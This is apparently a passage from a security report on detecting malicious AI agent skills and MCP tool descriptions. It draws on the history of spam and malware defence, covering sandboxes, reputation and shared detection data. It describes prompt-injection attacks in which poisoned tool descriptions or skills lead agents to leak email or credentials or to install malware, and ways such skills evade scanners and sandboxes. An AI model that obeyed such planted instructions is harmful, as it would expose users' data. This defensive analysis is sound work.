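Tool registries also get few of the user reports that Gmail's reputation scores relied on, so a tool that secretly copies files to an attacker can keep gaining installs without drawing complaints. Registries have to get evidence against a tool from scanners, researchers and the few victims who notice.

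Some reputation checks already run inside agents, but they cover known files, not publishers. VirusTotal describes two experimental plugins that look up files as an agent uses them. By default, one checks instruction files only by hash, to avoid uploading private prompts. The other can block a file only if VirusTotal has already flagged that exact hash, and by default it lets the agent continue if VirusTotal is unreachable. A new malicious skill would have no match in these lookups, whereas CAMP treated an unfamiliar file as a reason to warn the user.

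### Fifteen versions in two days

The postmark-mcp package, which copied agents' email to an outside address, showed how quickly a publisher can build an apparent track record. Postmark, the email service whose name the package used, says an impostor "built trust over 15 versions" and then added the backdoor in version 1.0.16.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. The fifteen harmless versions were therefore all released within about two days. A registry that displayed the package's age would have shown that it was almost new, even though the number of releases alone would have made it look well established.

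Paubox reports 1,643 downloads before the package's removal. Like the installation counts for the Paperclip skills, this figure does not measure the number of victims. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* reports that the package disappeared after Koi contacted its developer, though installed copies remained.

The package's name was probably the best evidence that it could be trusted. Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm, so a user searching there would have found the impostor and no genuine package to compare it with. A registry could prevent such impersonation by reserving a company's name for whoever controls its domain. The official MCP registry does something similar by tying each server's name to a GitHub account or a domain.

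Verifying names would not have stopped a dishonest publisher from using its own name. Pinning a version would have protected users who had installed an earlier one, if they read the new code before updating. For everyone else, a 90-day probation like CAMP's would have kept a warning on the package the whole time it was available, though honest packages released that week would have carried the same warning.

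### The cost to small publishers

Such warnings raise more false alarms when a registry has more honest newcomers. Take the earlier example of a registry with 30,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, and suppose that new publishers account for 3,000 skills, including 80 of the malicious ones. A warning on every new publisher's skill would cover 80% of the malicious skills, but 2,920 of the 3,000 warnings would be on harmless skills.

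Reputation is more useful for deciding which skills to examine more closely. A scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate had a precision of about 6% on the whole registry. If the registry ran it only on new publishers' skills, it would flag 72 malicious skills and 146 harmless ones, raising precision to 33%. It would miss the 20 malicious skills from established publishers, and attackers would have a reason to use older accounts. Gmail took a similar approach in 2006, using content filtering mainly for senders whose reputation was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

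Buchheit, a former Google engineer who created Gmail, argued that judging senders by reputation need not disadvantage charities, startups or mailing lists. He was responding to a plan by large internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery, and a score that anyone could earn for free was fairer than paid delivery. But a sender has to reach enough people to earn a score. Someone who writes a tool for a dozen colleagues may never have enough users to earn one, however careful they are.

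Rules for publishers also take time to learn. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with Gmail and Yahoo's 2024 requirements. Little changed for small senders, most of whom fell below Google's 5,000-message threshold. A tool registry could likewise ask for more proof as a tool gains users or requests access to sensitive files, so a hobbyist could share a calculator without registering a company.

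### The power of whoever keeps the score

A company that calculates reputations can decide which publishers reach an audience. Under Google's rules, a bulk sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3% can't get help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. If a tool registry made a similar decision by mistake, a small publisher could lose most of its users before anyone reviewed the case. The risk grows if one registry supplies most agents, or if its operator sells tools that compete with the ones it judges.

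Outsiders can't easily check scores that a company keeps private. In a comment on Buchheit's post, SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason said he would gladly use Google's reputation data if the company published it, but that blocklists were the only public data. Rajab and colleagues chose simple rules over a more complex learned model partly so that people at Google could understand and correct false positives. The simpler rules didn't help a software developer who saw only Chrome's warning.

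A registry could publish the evidence behind each judgment, including the account's age, its confirmed violations and any recent change of owner. Attackers would learn which signals to imitate, but a long record would still take just as long to build. Publishing install counts would give attackers more reason to inflate them, so a registry that does this should probably give the counts little weight.

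## Judging behavior by running the suspect item

A new publisher has no reputation, and its first tool may contain nothing that a content scanner recognizes, but a defender can still run the tool and record what it does. An attacker can keep rewriting a program that steals passwords, but every version has to read the passwords and send them somewhere.

### Normal behavior as short sequences

A program must ask the operating system to open a file or use the network, through requests known as system calls. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed recording which calls normally follow one another in a program and treating unfamiliar sequences as signs of an intrusion. This method requires a record of normal use but no sample of the attack.

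Their worked example is a program that normally makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here "mmap" places data in the program's memory, and "getrlimit" looks up how much of a resource the program may use. For each call, the method records which calls come one, two and three places later.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
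| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose the program runs again and the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". The new sequence has four pairs that are not in the table: "open" followed by "open" one place later, "open" followed by "open" three places later, "read" followed by "open" two places later, and "open" followed by "getrlimit" two places later. Eight calls contain 7 pairs one place apart, 6 two places apart and 5 three places apart, or 18 in total, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22%.

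The researchers tried the method on sendmail, a Unix program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages chosen to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. When they paired each call with the calls up to five places after it, they found only about 1,500 different pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

Successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A forwarding loop, a configuration mistake in which two accounts keep sending each other the same message, produced 1.8%. A threshold low enough to catch every attack would therefore also have raised a false alarm. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss some attacks, such as one that seizes a file before sendmail has restricted access to it, because sendmail would go on making its usual calls.

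The method works because a program's code is fixed and its behavior varies little. An agent can combine its tools differently for every request, so a list of its normal sequences might never be complete. The server behind a tool is an ordinary program and would be easier to profile.

### Why reading the code was not enough

Static analysis examines a program without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested how much an attacker could hinder it. They replaced fixed numbers in a program, such as the address of the next instruction, with calculations that always produced those numbers. A processor simply does the calculation, but a detector that only reads the code has to work out the result for every possible input. In one version, this meant solving a logic problem for which no known method is fast in every case.

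The researchers rewrote three worms in this way and checked that they still worked. Two of four commercial scanners then missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. The remaining detections relied at least partly on data in the files, which an attacker could also change. A more advanced detector searched for code that copied the program to a new location, regardless of the exact instructions. It missed all three rewritten worms, though it had recognized the originals.

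Three worms are a small sample, and nobody had yet seen this disguise in real malware, but the difficulty of the logic problem doesn't depend on the sample. Moser and colleagues concluded that detectors also had to run suspicious programs, because most disguises stop working once the code runs.

### Malware sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a defender runs a suspect item and records its actions. An antivirus emulator runs a file just long enough to expose hidden code, whereas a sandbox usually provides a complete computer and lets the program run for minutes.

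*What Malware Actually Does* (2026) describes a current setup that uses CAPEv2, an open-source sandbox, to run each sample on a virtual Windows 10 computer. The computer is restored to a clean state before the next sample. The researchers left the network connected to record attempts to reach an attacker's server.

Running the samples revealed much more about some malware families than others. It produced detailed behavior records for 61 of 65 samples of Vidar, which steals passwords, but for only 91 of 244 samples of AsyncRAT, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. It produced none for the 200 samples of Phorpiex, which spreads spam and other malware. All of these files were known malware, so an empty record is poor evidence that a file is harmless.

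A malicious program may do nothing during a test because its server is offline, or because it is waiting for a certain date or a particular company's network. It may also look for signs of a sandbox, such as virtual-machine hardware and a lack of documents or browsing history, and behave harmlessly if it finds them. Sandbox developers have made their environments more realistic, and some use forced execution, which steers a program into code it would otherwise skip. This exposes more behavior but can't guarantee that every harmful action appears.

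### Monitoring on the user's machine

The alternative is to watch programs while people use them. Forrest and colleagues analyzed their recordings afterward, but suggested that the operating system could check each call its most powerful programs made as they ran. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also recorded normal behavior in a live user environment for their 1998 follow-up, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. Antivirus products later adopted similar continuous monitoring, mostly with rules for suspicious actions.

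Malware that waits for a real victim will act under such a monitor, but by then the victim's files are at risk. Forrest and colleagues noted that the abnormal behavior in most of the attacks they studied was very brief. If a monitor stops a program that has encrypted 20 of a user's 10,000 files, it has prevented most of the damage, and a backup may restore those 20. Stopping a password-stealing program just after it has sent the passwords achieves much less, because the attacker already has them.

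### Putting an agent in the sandbox

A skill consists largely of instructions, so a skill sandbox needs an agent to follow them. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox that records the agent's actions, along with network requests, file changes and attempts to read the settings where programs often keep passwords. SandyClaw also decrypts the sandbox's network traffic to look for stolen data.

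In August, the security company Zenity (2026) announced a free service of this kind, AI Total. A live agent uses the skill in a sandbox that contains bait, such as realistic fake credentials, and the service compares the skill's actions with its stated purpose. Zenity says it found dozens of malicious skills this way, including one with more than 250,000 installs that had gone undetected for months. More than 30% of the dangerous skills used the agent to download and run malware. But the announcement gives no false-positive rate, and Zenity sells agent security. As with VirusTotal, attackers who probed the service would have to hand over a copy of the skill.

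Two papers from 2026 report error rates. Truong-Le and colleagues, whose tests of Cisco's scanner were discussed earlier, also built a detector that combines a language model's reading of the skill, matches with static rules, and a record of the skill's behavior in a sandbox. In the sandbox, Claude Opus 4.8 used each skill once, for up to 300 seconds. The researchers told it to try the skill's ordinary functions with dummy data, skip anything unsafe, and write down what it skipped. Other software recorded system calls, network traffic, and file changes.

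The researchers compared their results by F1, the score that macro-F1 averages over malicious and harmless skills:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall than their ordinary average is. For instance, precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.35 average about 0.63 but give an F1 of 0.50. The table shows the results for 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

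| Evidence given to the detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static rules | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Adding the sandbox record helped the detector most. Static rules alone made it too cautious about flagging skills, and it missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. Combining the rules with the sandbox record helped it find five more malicious skills with no additional false alarms.

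However, the improvement may not come entirely from running the skills. When Claude refused an instruction, its refusal went into the sandbox record, and the scoring rules could count the instruction as evidence if it came from the skill's own files. A clearly dangerous instruction that Claude had refused scored at least 85 out of 100, while a medium-severity action recorded in the sandbox normally scored 70. The first detector in the table relied only on Qwen models to read the skill. The detectors with sandbox records also used Claude's reading, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of running a skill from the benefit of having a second model read it.

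One false alarm also shows that a detector can misjudge an item even with a good record of its behavior. A research tool's documentation told users to download and run the vendor's installation script, and the tool sent a password-like key to the service that needed it. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the cutoff of 35 for malicious behavior, and part of the final report described the installation command as benign. The detector still labeled the skill malicious, with a score of 92.

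The false-positive rate of 8.3% was measured on only 60 harmless skills, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 18%. Some of those skills came from a curated list, and nobody had independently confirmed that they were harmless. In the earlier example registry, where only one skill in 300 is malicious, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.06. Truong-Le and colleagues did not repeat the sandbox runs or test skills designed to evade their detector.

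### Following a planted secret

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs skills in a sandbox and judges them by what happens to sensitive data. When the agent tries to read a private login key, it receives a unique marker instead. The sandbox tracks that marker through the agent's text and any programs that process it. If data derived from the marker goes to an unapproved internet address, the detector flags the skill. It also flags skills that change files outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

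The tracking lets a skill read a key or use the network for a legitimate reason without triggering an alarm. When the researchers turned the tracking off, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, but detection hardly changed.

Ji and colleagues first tested their detector on 450 malicious samples, including disguised versions of the same skills, and 150 harmless ones. It caught 96.7% of the malicious samples and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. On 622 malicious skills found in the wild, also tested in original and disguised forms, it caught 87.3% on average. They also found that many malicious skills could get past existing scanners after changes that preserved their harmful behavior.

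The 2% false-positive rate comes from the first test and amounts to three samples. The second test contained no harmless skills, so there is no false-positive rate to go with its 87.3% detection rate. The researchers also left out 81 wild skills that they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. Counting all of those as misses would lower the detection rate to about 77%.

Running a skill also takes time. The detector needed about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. At that rate, one sandbox would need about 119 days to run the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' snapshot of ClawHub. Ji and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for a single check before installation, but a registry that repeated the test every day would need about 120 sandboxes running constantly.

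Some harm may appear only in a later task. For example, *Trust Me, Import This* studies skills that lead a coding agent to choose an attacker's software package while it works on an ordinary programming request. A sandbox that never gives the agent such a request would record nothing harmful.

### Instructions that the agent does not follow

Ji and colleagues' detector missed most of the skills it failed to catch in the wild because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out.

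When a processor reaches a virus's instruction to delete a file, it executes the instruction as the manufacturer defined it, and so does every compatible processor. The virus may behave differently on another date or computer, but an analyst can usually trace the difference to a condition in the code. A sentence planted in tool metadata, however, has an effect only if a language model acts on it, and the model may follow, ignore or refuse it.

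Models differ greatly in how readily they follow planted instructions. In *MCPTox*, the test of 20 agents that TechRadar reported, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in tool descriptions and recorded which tools each model then tried to use. The attacks succeeded about twice as often against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model, as on average. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the differences between them still show why a clean result with one model is weak evidence about another. A scanner company might test with a cautious model while its customers use a more obedient one.

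The same model can also respond differently to the same text. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that when American government researchers repeated attacks that tried to take control of agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. NIST, the standards agency that published the work, suggests that repeated attempts may give more realistic results than single ones.

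If a model obeys a planted instruction on a fraction *q* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs include at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 10%, one run misses the attack 90% of the time, and five runs miss it 59% of the time. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of observing it. For *q* = 1%, 100 runs have a 37% chance of revealing no harmful action. If 10,000 agents each encountered that instruction once, it would work on about 100 of them.

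A cautious model is therefore a poor substitute for a victim unless the sandbox records its refusals, as Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox does. But a refusal reflects only the model's assessment of the text, so the tester is again relying on a language model as the judge.

Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent that follows every instruction, as a counterpart to forced execution of malware. This would reveal what a skill could make an obedient model do. It might also produce false alarms, because a legitimate maintenance skill may contain instructions for deleting a database that apply only when the user asks. The agent would still have to judge which instructions apply, and an attacker could write text to influence that judgment. An attacker could even include an instruction for the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox.

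### What a test can show about a bare description

A sandbox that ran the code of Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator would have recorded only an addition. In *MCPTox*, the attack does not require the poisoned tool to run, because the model carries out the harmful action with a legitimate tool from another server.

Running a tool's code is useful when the code itself may be unsafe. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* compared static analysis with a sandbox on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The sandbox flagged all nine, including seven written in JavaScript that the static analyzer had missed. The test included no safe servers, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs a tool and checks whether text from files or other outside sources appears in the output that an agent would pass to its model. That output could contain instructions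 too.

A tool's description can also be used to judge its code. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) infers from the description which files the tool should need, then calls the tool and checks whether it can reach others. If a note-taking tool opens a file of login keys, the description and the code don't match. This check helps with careless developers and clumsy attackers, but someone who controls the description can claim that the tool needs access to everything.

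To test the effect of the description itself, a scanner has to give it to a model along with other tools and a user's request. The tools don't need to work, because the scanner only records which ones the model tries to use. The scanner can then repeat the request without the suspect description and compare the results. If the model tries to read a private key when asked to add two numbers, but only when the calculator's description is present, the description is almost certainly the cause.

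The result of a test depends on which requests and other tools it includes. A false rule about email has no visible effect unless the model has a mail tool and the user asks it to send a message. A thorough test of one description might use 50 common tools with 20 requests for each, then repeat every combination 30 times on five models. That makes 150,000 runs, which would take more than 17 days at ten seconds each, one after another. A registry could run only a small selection of these, and an attacker could write an instruction that takes effect only under conditions the selection leaves out.

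*MCPTox* counts an attack as a failure if the model tries to use the poisoned tool instead of the legitimate one, because that is less stealthy. A scanner should still treat this as a warning, since the description has changed the model's behavior.

The application that runs the agent can avoid some of this guesswork by checking each tool call in normal use. It has the user's model, tools and request, and it can hold a call before the tool acts. But the check depends on what the user wanted. In Invariant Labs' experiment with a trusted mail server, the agent made an ordinary call to send a message, and only the recipient was wrong. An application could catch that by comparing the address with the one the user gave. If the user had just asked the agent to "send this to the accountant", the application would first have to identify the accountant.

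## Attacker economics and shared detection data

Scanners, sandboxes and publisher checks rarely stop every attack, but they make each successful attack more expensive. Whether attackers give up depends on how much a successful attack earns them. The best evidence comes from spam, because researchers found a way to count a spammer's customers.

### What 350 million messages earned

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues studied Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that an operator controls remotely). Storm's operators sent commands through intermediate computers. The researchers ran eight of these computers and altered some of the commands so that the resulting spam linked to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. The copy recorded who reached the purchase page but took no payment details.

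About 350 million pharmacy messages over 26 days produced 28 would-be buyers, or one per 12.5 million messages. Their orders would have totaled $2,731.88. Because their computers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's network, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign earned around $7,000 a day and would earn $3.5 million if it ran for a year without pause. They warned against applying these rates to other spam.

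People installed free software far more readily than they bought drugs. Storm also sent about 120 million messages designed to get recipients to install the botnet's own program. The researchers replaced that program with a harmless one, which ran on 541 computers, or about one per 220,000 messages. A malicious skill is more like this spam than the drug spam, since the victim installs something and pays nothing.

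### Why a little more blocking can ruin a bulk sender

Spammers who advertised for a pharmacy business kept roughly half of each sale. At that share, a million of the messages in the study earned $3.90. Hiring someone to send a million messages cost a little under $80, so the campaign would have made money only if sending cost about one-twentieth as much. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves and paid for little beyond a few programmers.

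Suppose sending a million messages costs $3.50 and brings in $3.90 when filters block 95% of them. If the filters improve to 96%, deliveries fall by a fifth, from 50,000 to 40,000 per million, so revenue falls to $3.12. The sender now loses 38 cents on every million messages, and sending more increases the loss.

A second attacker might spend $2,000 preparing 20 messages to one company, hoping to steal something worth $100,000. If filters deliver a share *d* of the messages and each delivered message has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.05*d*)²⁰. The table compares the two attackers using these illustrative costs.

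| Share of messages blocked | Bulk sender's profit per million messages | Targeted attacker's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.40 | About $2,900 |
| 96% | −$0.38 | About $1,900 |
| 97% | −$1.16 | About $1,000 |

A targeted attacker can write for one reader and test the message before sending it, so a filter that blocks 96% of bulk spam may block a much smaller share of targeted mail.

Better blocking can also increase the amount of spam. A spammer whose costs are mostly fixed can make up for losing half of their messages to filters by sending twice as many. According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters led spammers to send more messages.

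### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and made more than 100 purchases of drugs, herbal products, replica luxury goods and software. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. According to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), the banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis.

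Other services were concentrated too, with one company having registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But spammers could buy new domains in bulk for less than a dollar each and rent new servers almost at once, whereas opening an account with another bank took days or weeks. Few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study and found only one new bank.

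"Click Trajectories" proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks listed as handling spammers' sales. Investigators could keep the list current with a few test purchases, which they could make faster than sellers could find new banks. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks that handled most of the sales in the study would end spam, since spammers had recovered from heavy blows before. The study also left out spam that sells nothing, such as messages meant to steal passwords.

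Sellers adapted to pressure on payments. McCoy explains in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that investigators had to buy something to find out which account received the money, so payment companies working for counterfeiters began to screen out test purchases. These companies also shared blacklists with one another, much as defenders do.

Payment pressure can also affect some malware. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, includes fake antivirus programs among the goods that depend on card payments. But someone who uses a skill to steal passwords or cryptocurrency doesn't need a merchant account. One exception is the financial-advice skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub. Its publisher earned commissions, which the companies paying them could have stopped.

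### The McColo shutdown

On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after a *Washington Post* investigation. McColo's servers had controlled six major botnets (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). The hijacked computers were still infected but no longer received commands. McColo found another connection four days later, and its botnets sent spam again for the few hours that connection lasted.

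Using Google's figures, *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam volumes began to rise two weeks after the shutdown and took four months to return to their earlier level. During the recovery, a single botnet, Mega-D, sent up to 48% of the spam that one security company's traps collected (eWeek). Google's researchers thought spammers were building sturdier botnets and running some below capacity to attract less attention. The shutdown had removed servers that spammers could replace, but left demand for their services intact.

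Reports of the initial drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts it at about 60% of attempted deliveries. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, suggests the lowest figures came from providers that counted only the spam left after blocklists had removed most of the botnets' mail. At the British internet provider that Clayton studied, blocklists caught a smaller share of spam after the shutdown because much of the spam they were good at catching had disappeared, not because anyone had learned to evade them.

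### What a large mail provider could see

Suppose a spammer sends one message to each of 10 million addresses, out of a billion in use. A given user has a 1% chance of receiving it, and a user who does has no other copies to compare it with. A provider with 100 million mailboxes receives about a million copies, and if one recipient in 1,000 reports the message, the provider gets about 1,000 reports. It can then remove the other copies, including unopened ones.

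Google had this kind of view in early 2009, when its Postini service handled more than 2 billion business email connections a day (eWeek). Smaller mail servers got part of the benefit through shared blocklists, some of which used spam traps, addresses that receive no legitimate mail. Kanich and colleagues found that of 40,864 computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers recorded them receiving orders to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half.

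Mail servers could also share counts of similar messages. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse collected short fingerprints designed to stay the same after small changes to a message, so a server could learn that thousands of others had received nearly the same text. High counts identified bulk mail, including newsletters people wanted, so each server still needed a list of legitimate bulk senders.

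### Shared samples and common names

Antivirus companies learned of new viruses mainly from their own customers, so one company might have a sample weeks before another. Competing companies therefore began exchanging samples around 1990. This let each company protect its customers from viruses that had so far reached only a competitor's customers. The companies still competed on how quickly and accurately their products detected viruses.

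Researchers also needed to know when two companies were describing the same virus. In 1991 members of the Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO) agreed on a naming scheme that gave each virus a family name, followed by labels for its variants. The WildList, which Joe Wells started in 1993, recorded which viruses were infecting people's computers, not just those in researchers' collections. Its main list included viruses reported by at least two contributors.

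Antivirus companies continued to use different names for the same malware because they had to release detection before they could consult one another. Some companies called a worm that spread in early 2006 Nyxem, while others called it Blackmal or MyWife. In 2005, MITRE, an American research organization, began assigning each major threat a common number, but the project lasted only a few years and could not have numbered the tens of thousands of variants appearing every few months.

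Sharing detection data can also spread mistakes. In 2010 Kaspersky uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal after deliberately setting its own product to flag 10 of them. Within ten days, as many as 14 other companies flagged those files. They had apparently copied Kaspersky's verdicts without checking the files.

### Counting malicious skills

Published estimates of the share of agent skills that are malicious range from about 0.3% to 12%. In February 2026, the security company Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub and attributed 335 of them to one campaign. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984. The antivirus company ESET later flagged more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of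 Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

| Count | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, without the largest campaign | 6 | 2,522 | 0.2% |
| Snyk | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| ESET | Over 3,000 | About 900,000 | About 0.3% |

One campaign accounts for nearly all of Koi's 11.9%. Without it, Koi's rate is close to ESET's. A burst of clones has a large effect on a small registry's rate, but the same 341 skills would be 0.04% of ESET's collection.

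Snyk's figure is lower than Koi's partly because it counts only skills that a person confirmed. Its scanner found 534 skills with at least one critical problem, but the researchers didn't have time to review everything it flagged, so 76 is a minimum. They counted multiple versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under a new name or author separately. One party produced more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern.

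VirusTotal had analyzed just over 3,000 skills, and 314 of them came from a single ClawHub account (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). All 314 were malicious and posed as tools for tasks such as tracking finances or analyzing social media. VirusTotal and Koi examined the same registry within days of each other, so their counts probably overlap heavily and can't be added. Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills (Help Net Security), but without the number examined, we can't calculate a rate.

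None of these counts covers bare tool descriptions.

### What registries could share

VirusTotal examined one of the 314 skills as a sample, and no antivirus engine flagged it. The skill contained almost no code and sent users elsewhere to download a program. Sixteen engines flagged the program for Mac users, and further analysis identified it as a variant of Atomic Stealer, a known malware family that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The antivirus companies' shared knowledge was useful only once someone followed the skill's instructions to the program.

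After confirming that one skill leads to Atomic Stealer, a registry can search for others with the same download address, similar instructions or the same publisher. The attacker can change the address for less than a dollar, as spammers did, but making 300 skills differ in every respect takes more work. Limiting how many skills a new account may publish would also have slowed this campaign, though an attacker could spread the skills over many accounts.

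Registries were slow to use security findings in early February. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report, 8 of the 76 confirmed malicious skills were still available on ClawHub, and some matched patterns that other researchers had already described. They concluded that the field still lacked a workable way to act on such findings. ClawHub began scanning with VirusTotal that month, but an attacker removed from ClawHub can still publish the same skill elsewhere.

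A useful exchange between registries would include the skill and the evidence against it, so that each registry could check the case. If registries shared only verdicts, they could repeat what happened with Kaspersky's harmless files, and one false positive could remove an honest developer's skill from every catalogue.

The maker of a popular client could collect hashes of the tool descriptions that reach its users without going through a registry, and warn everyone when researchers confirm that one is malicious. Hashes would reveal little about private tools, but they would miss descriptions that the server altered slightly for each user. Sending the full text would let the client maker match similar descriptions, though this could expose a company's internal systems.

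### Bulk clones or targeted attacks

If most attacks are bulk clones, registries could probably contain them as large mail providers contained spam. Attackers would keep publishing malicious skills, but registries would remove most before many people installed them. The counts so far support this forecast. The 341 malicious skills Koi counted came from at most seven campaigns, and catching the largest campaign would have removed 98% of them.

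If attacks are few and aimed at particular victims, the history of malware is a better guide than the history of spam. Each attack would use new text and a new account, so defenders might have no second copy to compare it with. They would depend more on limiting what an agent can do and on investigating after a theft.

The counts can't settle the question, because clones are much easier to find. A researcher who recognizes one can find the rest, whereas a skill written for one company's staff may never enter a public catalogue. A few such skills could also do more damage than hundreds of clones. If each of Koi's 335 clones earned $100 and each of the other six malicious skills earned $50,000, the six would account for about 90% of the total. Nobody has published figures for what any of these skills earned.

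For public registries, the evidence supports the first forecast, at least for the attacks that reach the most people. We can infer little from it about companies with valuable data, where an attacker may find it worthwhile to prepare a skill for a single target. The Paperclip clones fall between these cases, because the attacker copied a whole family of skills but waited six days before making them harmful.

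### Cheaper variants and cheaper reviews

Language models make it cheaper both to write unique variants and to review them. Holzbauer and colleagues' analysis cost one cent per skill. If writing and reviewing each cost that much, an attacker would pay $3.35 for 335 differently worded skills, and a defender would pay $9,000 to review 900,000 skills. The defender pays more because it has to review the legitimate skills too, but a large registry could easily afford it.

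People still have to check the skills that a reviewing model flags. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of those 900,000 skills, people would have about 45,000 false alarms to examine, which would take 3,750 hours at five minutes each. Grouping skills that a model summarizes in the same way would reduce the number of separate decisions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can now write malware entirely as plain-language instructions, which requires little technical knowledge. This could bring in more attackers, many of whom would probably copy one another and be fairly easy to catch.

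Automation may change targeted attacks more. Help Net Security describes an operator who connected more than 10 AI models to hacking tools and used reusable instructions to carry details about targets from one campaign to the next. The targets included government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand.

In the earlier example, the targeted attacker spent $2,000 on a victim and had about a 5% chance of success when filters blocked 95% of messages. The attack broke even only if the victim's data was worth about $41,000. If a language model cut the preparation cost to $50, the attacker would break even at about $1,000, and many small businesses and individuals would become worth targeting. Attackers could then write a separate skill for each of thousands of victims, and a registry's search for near-copies would find few.
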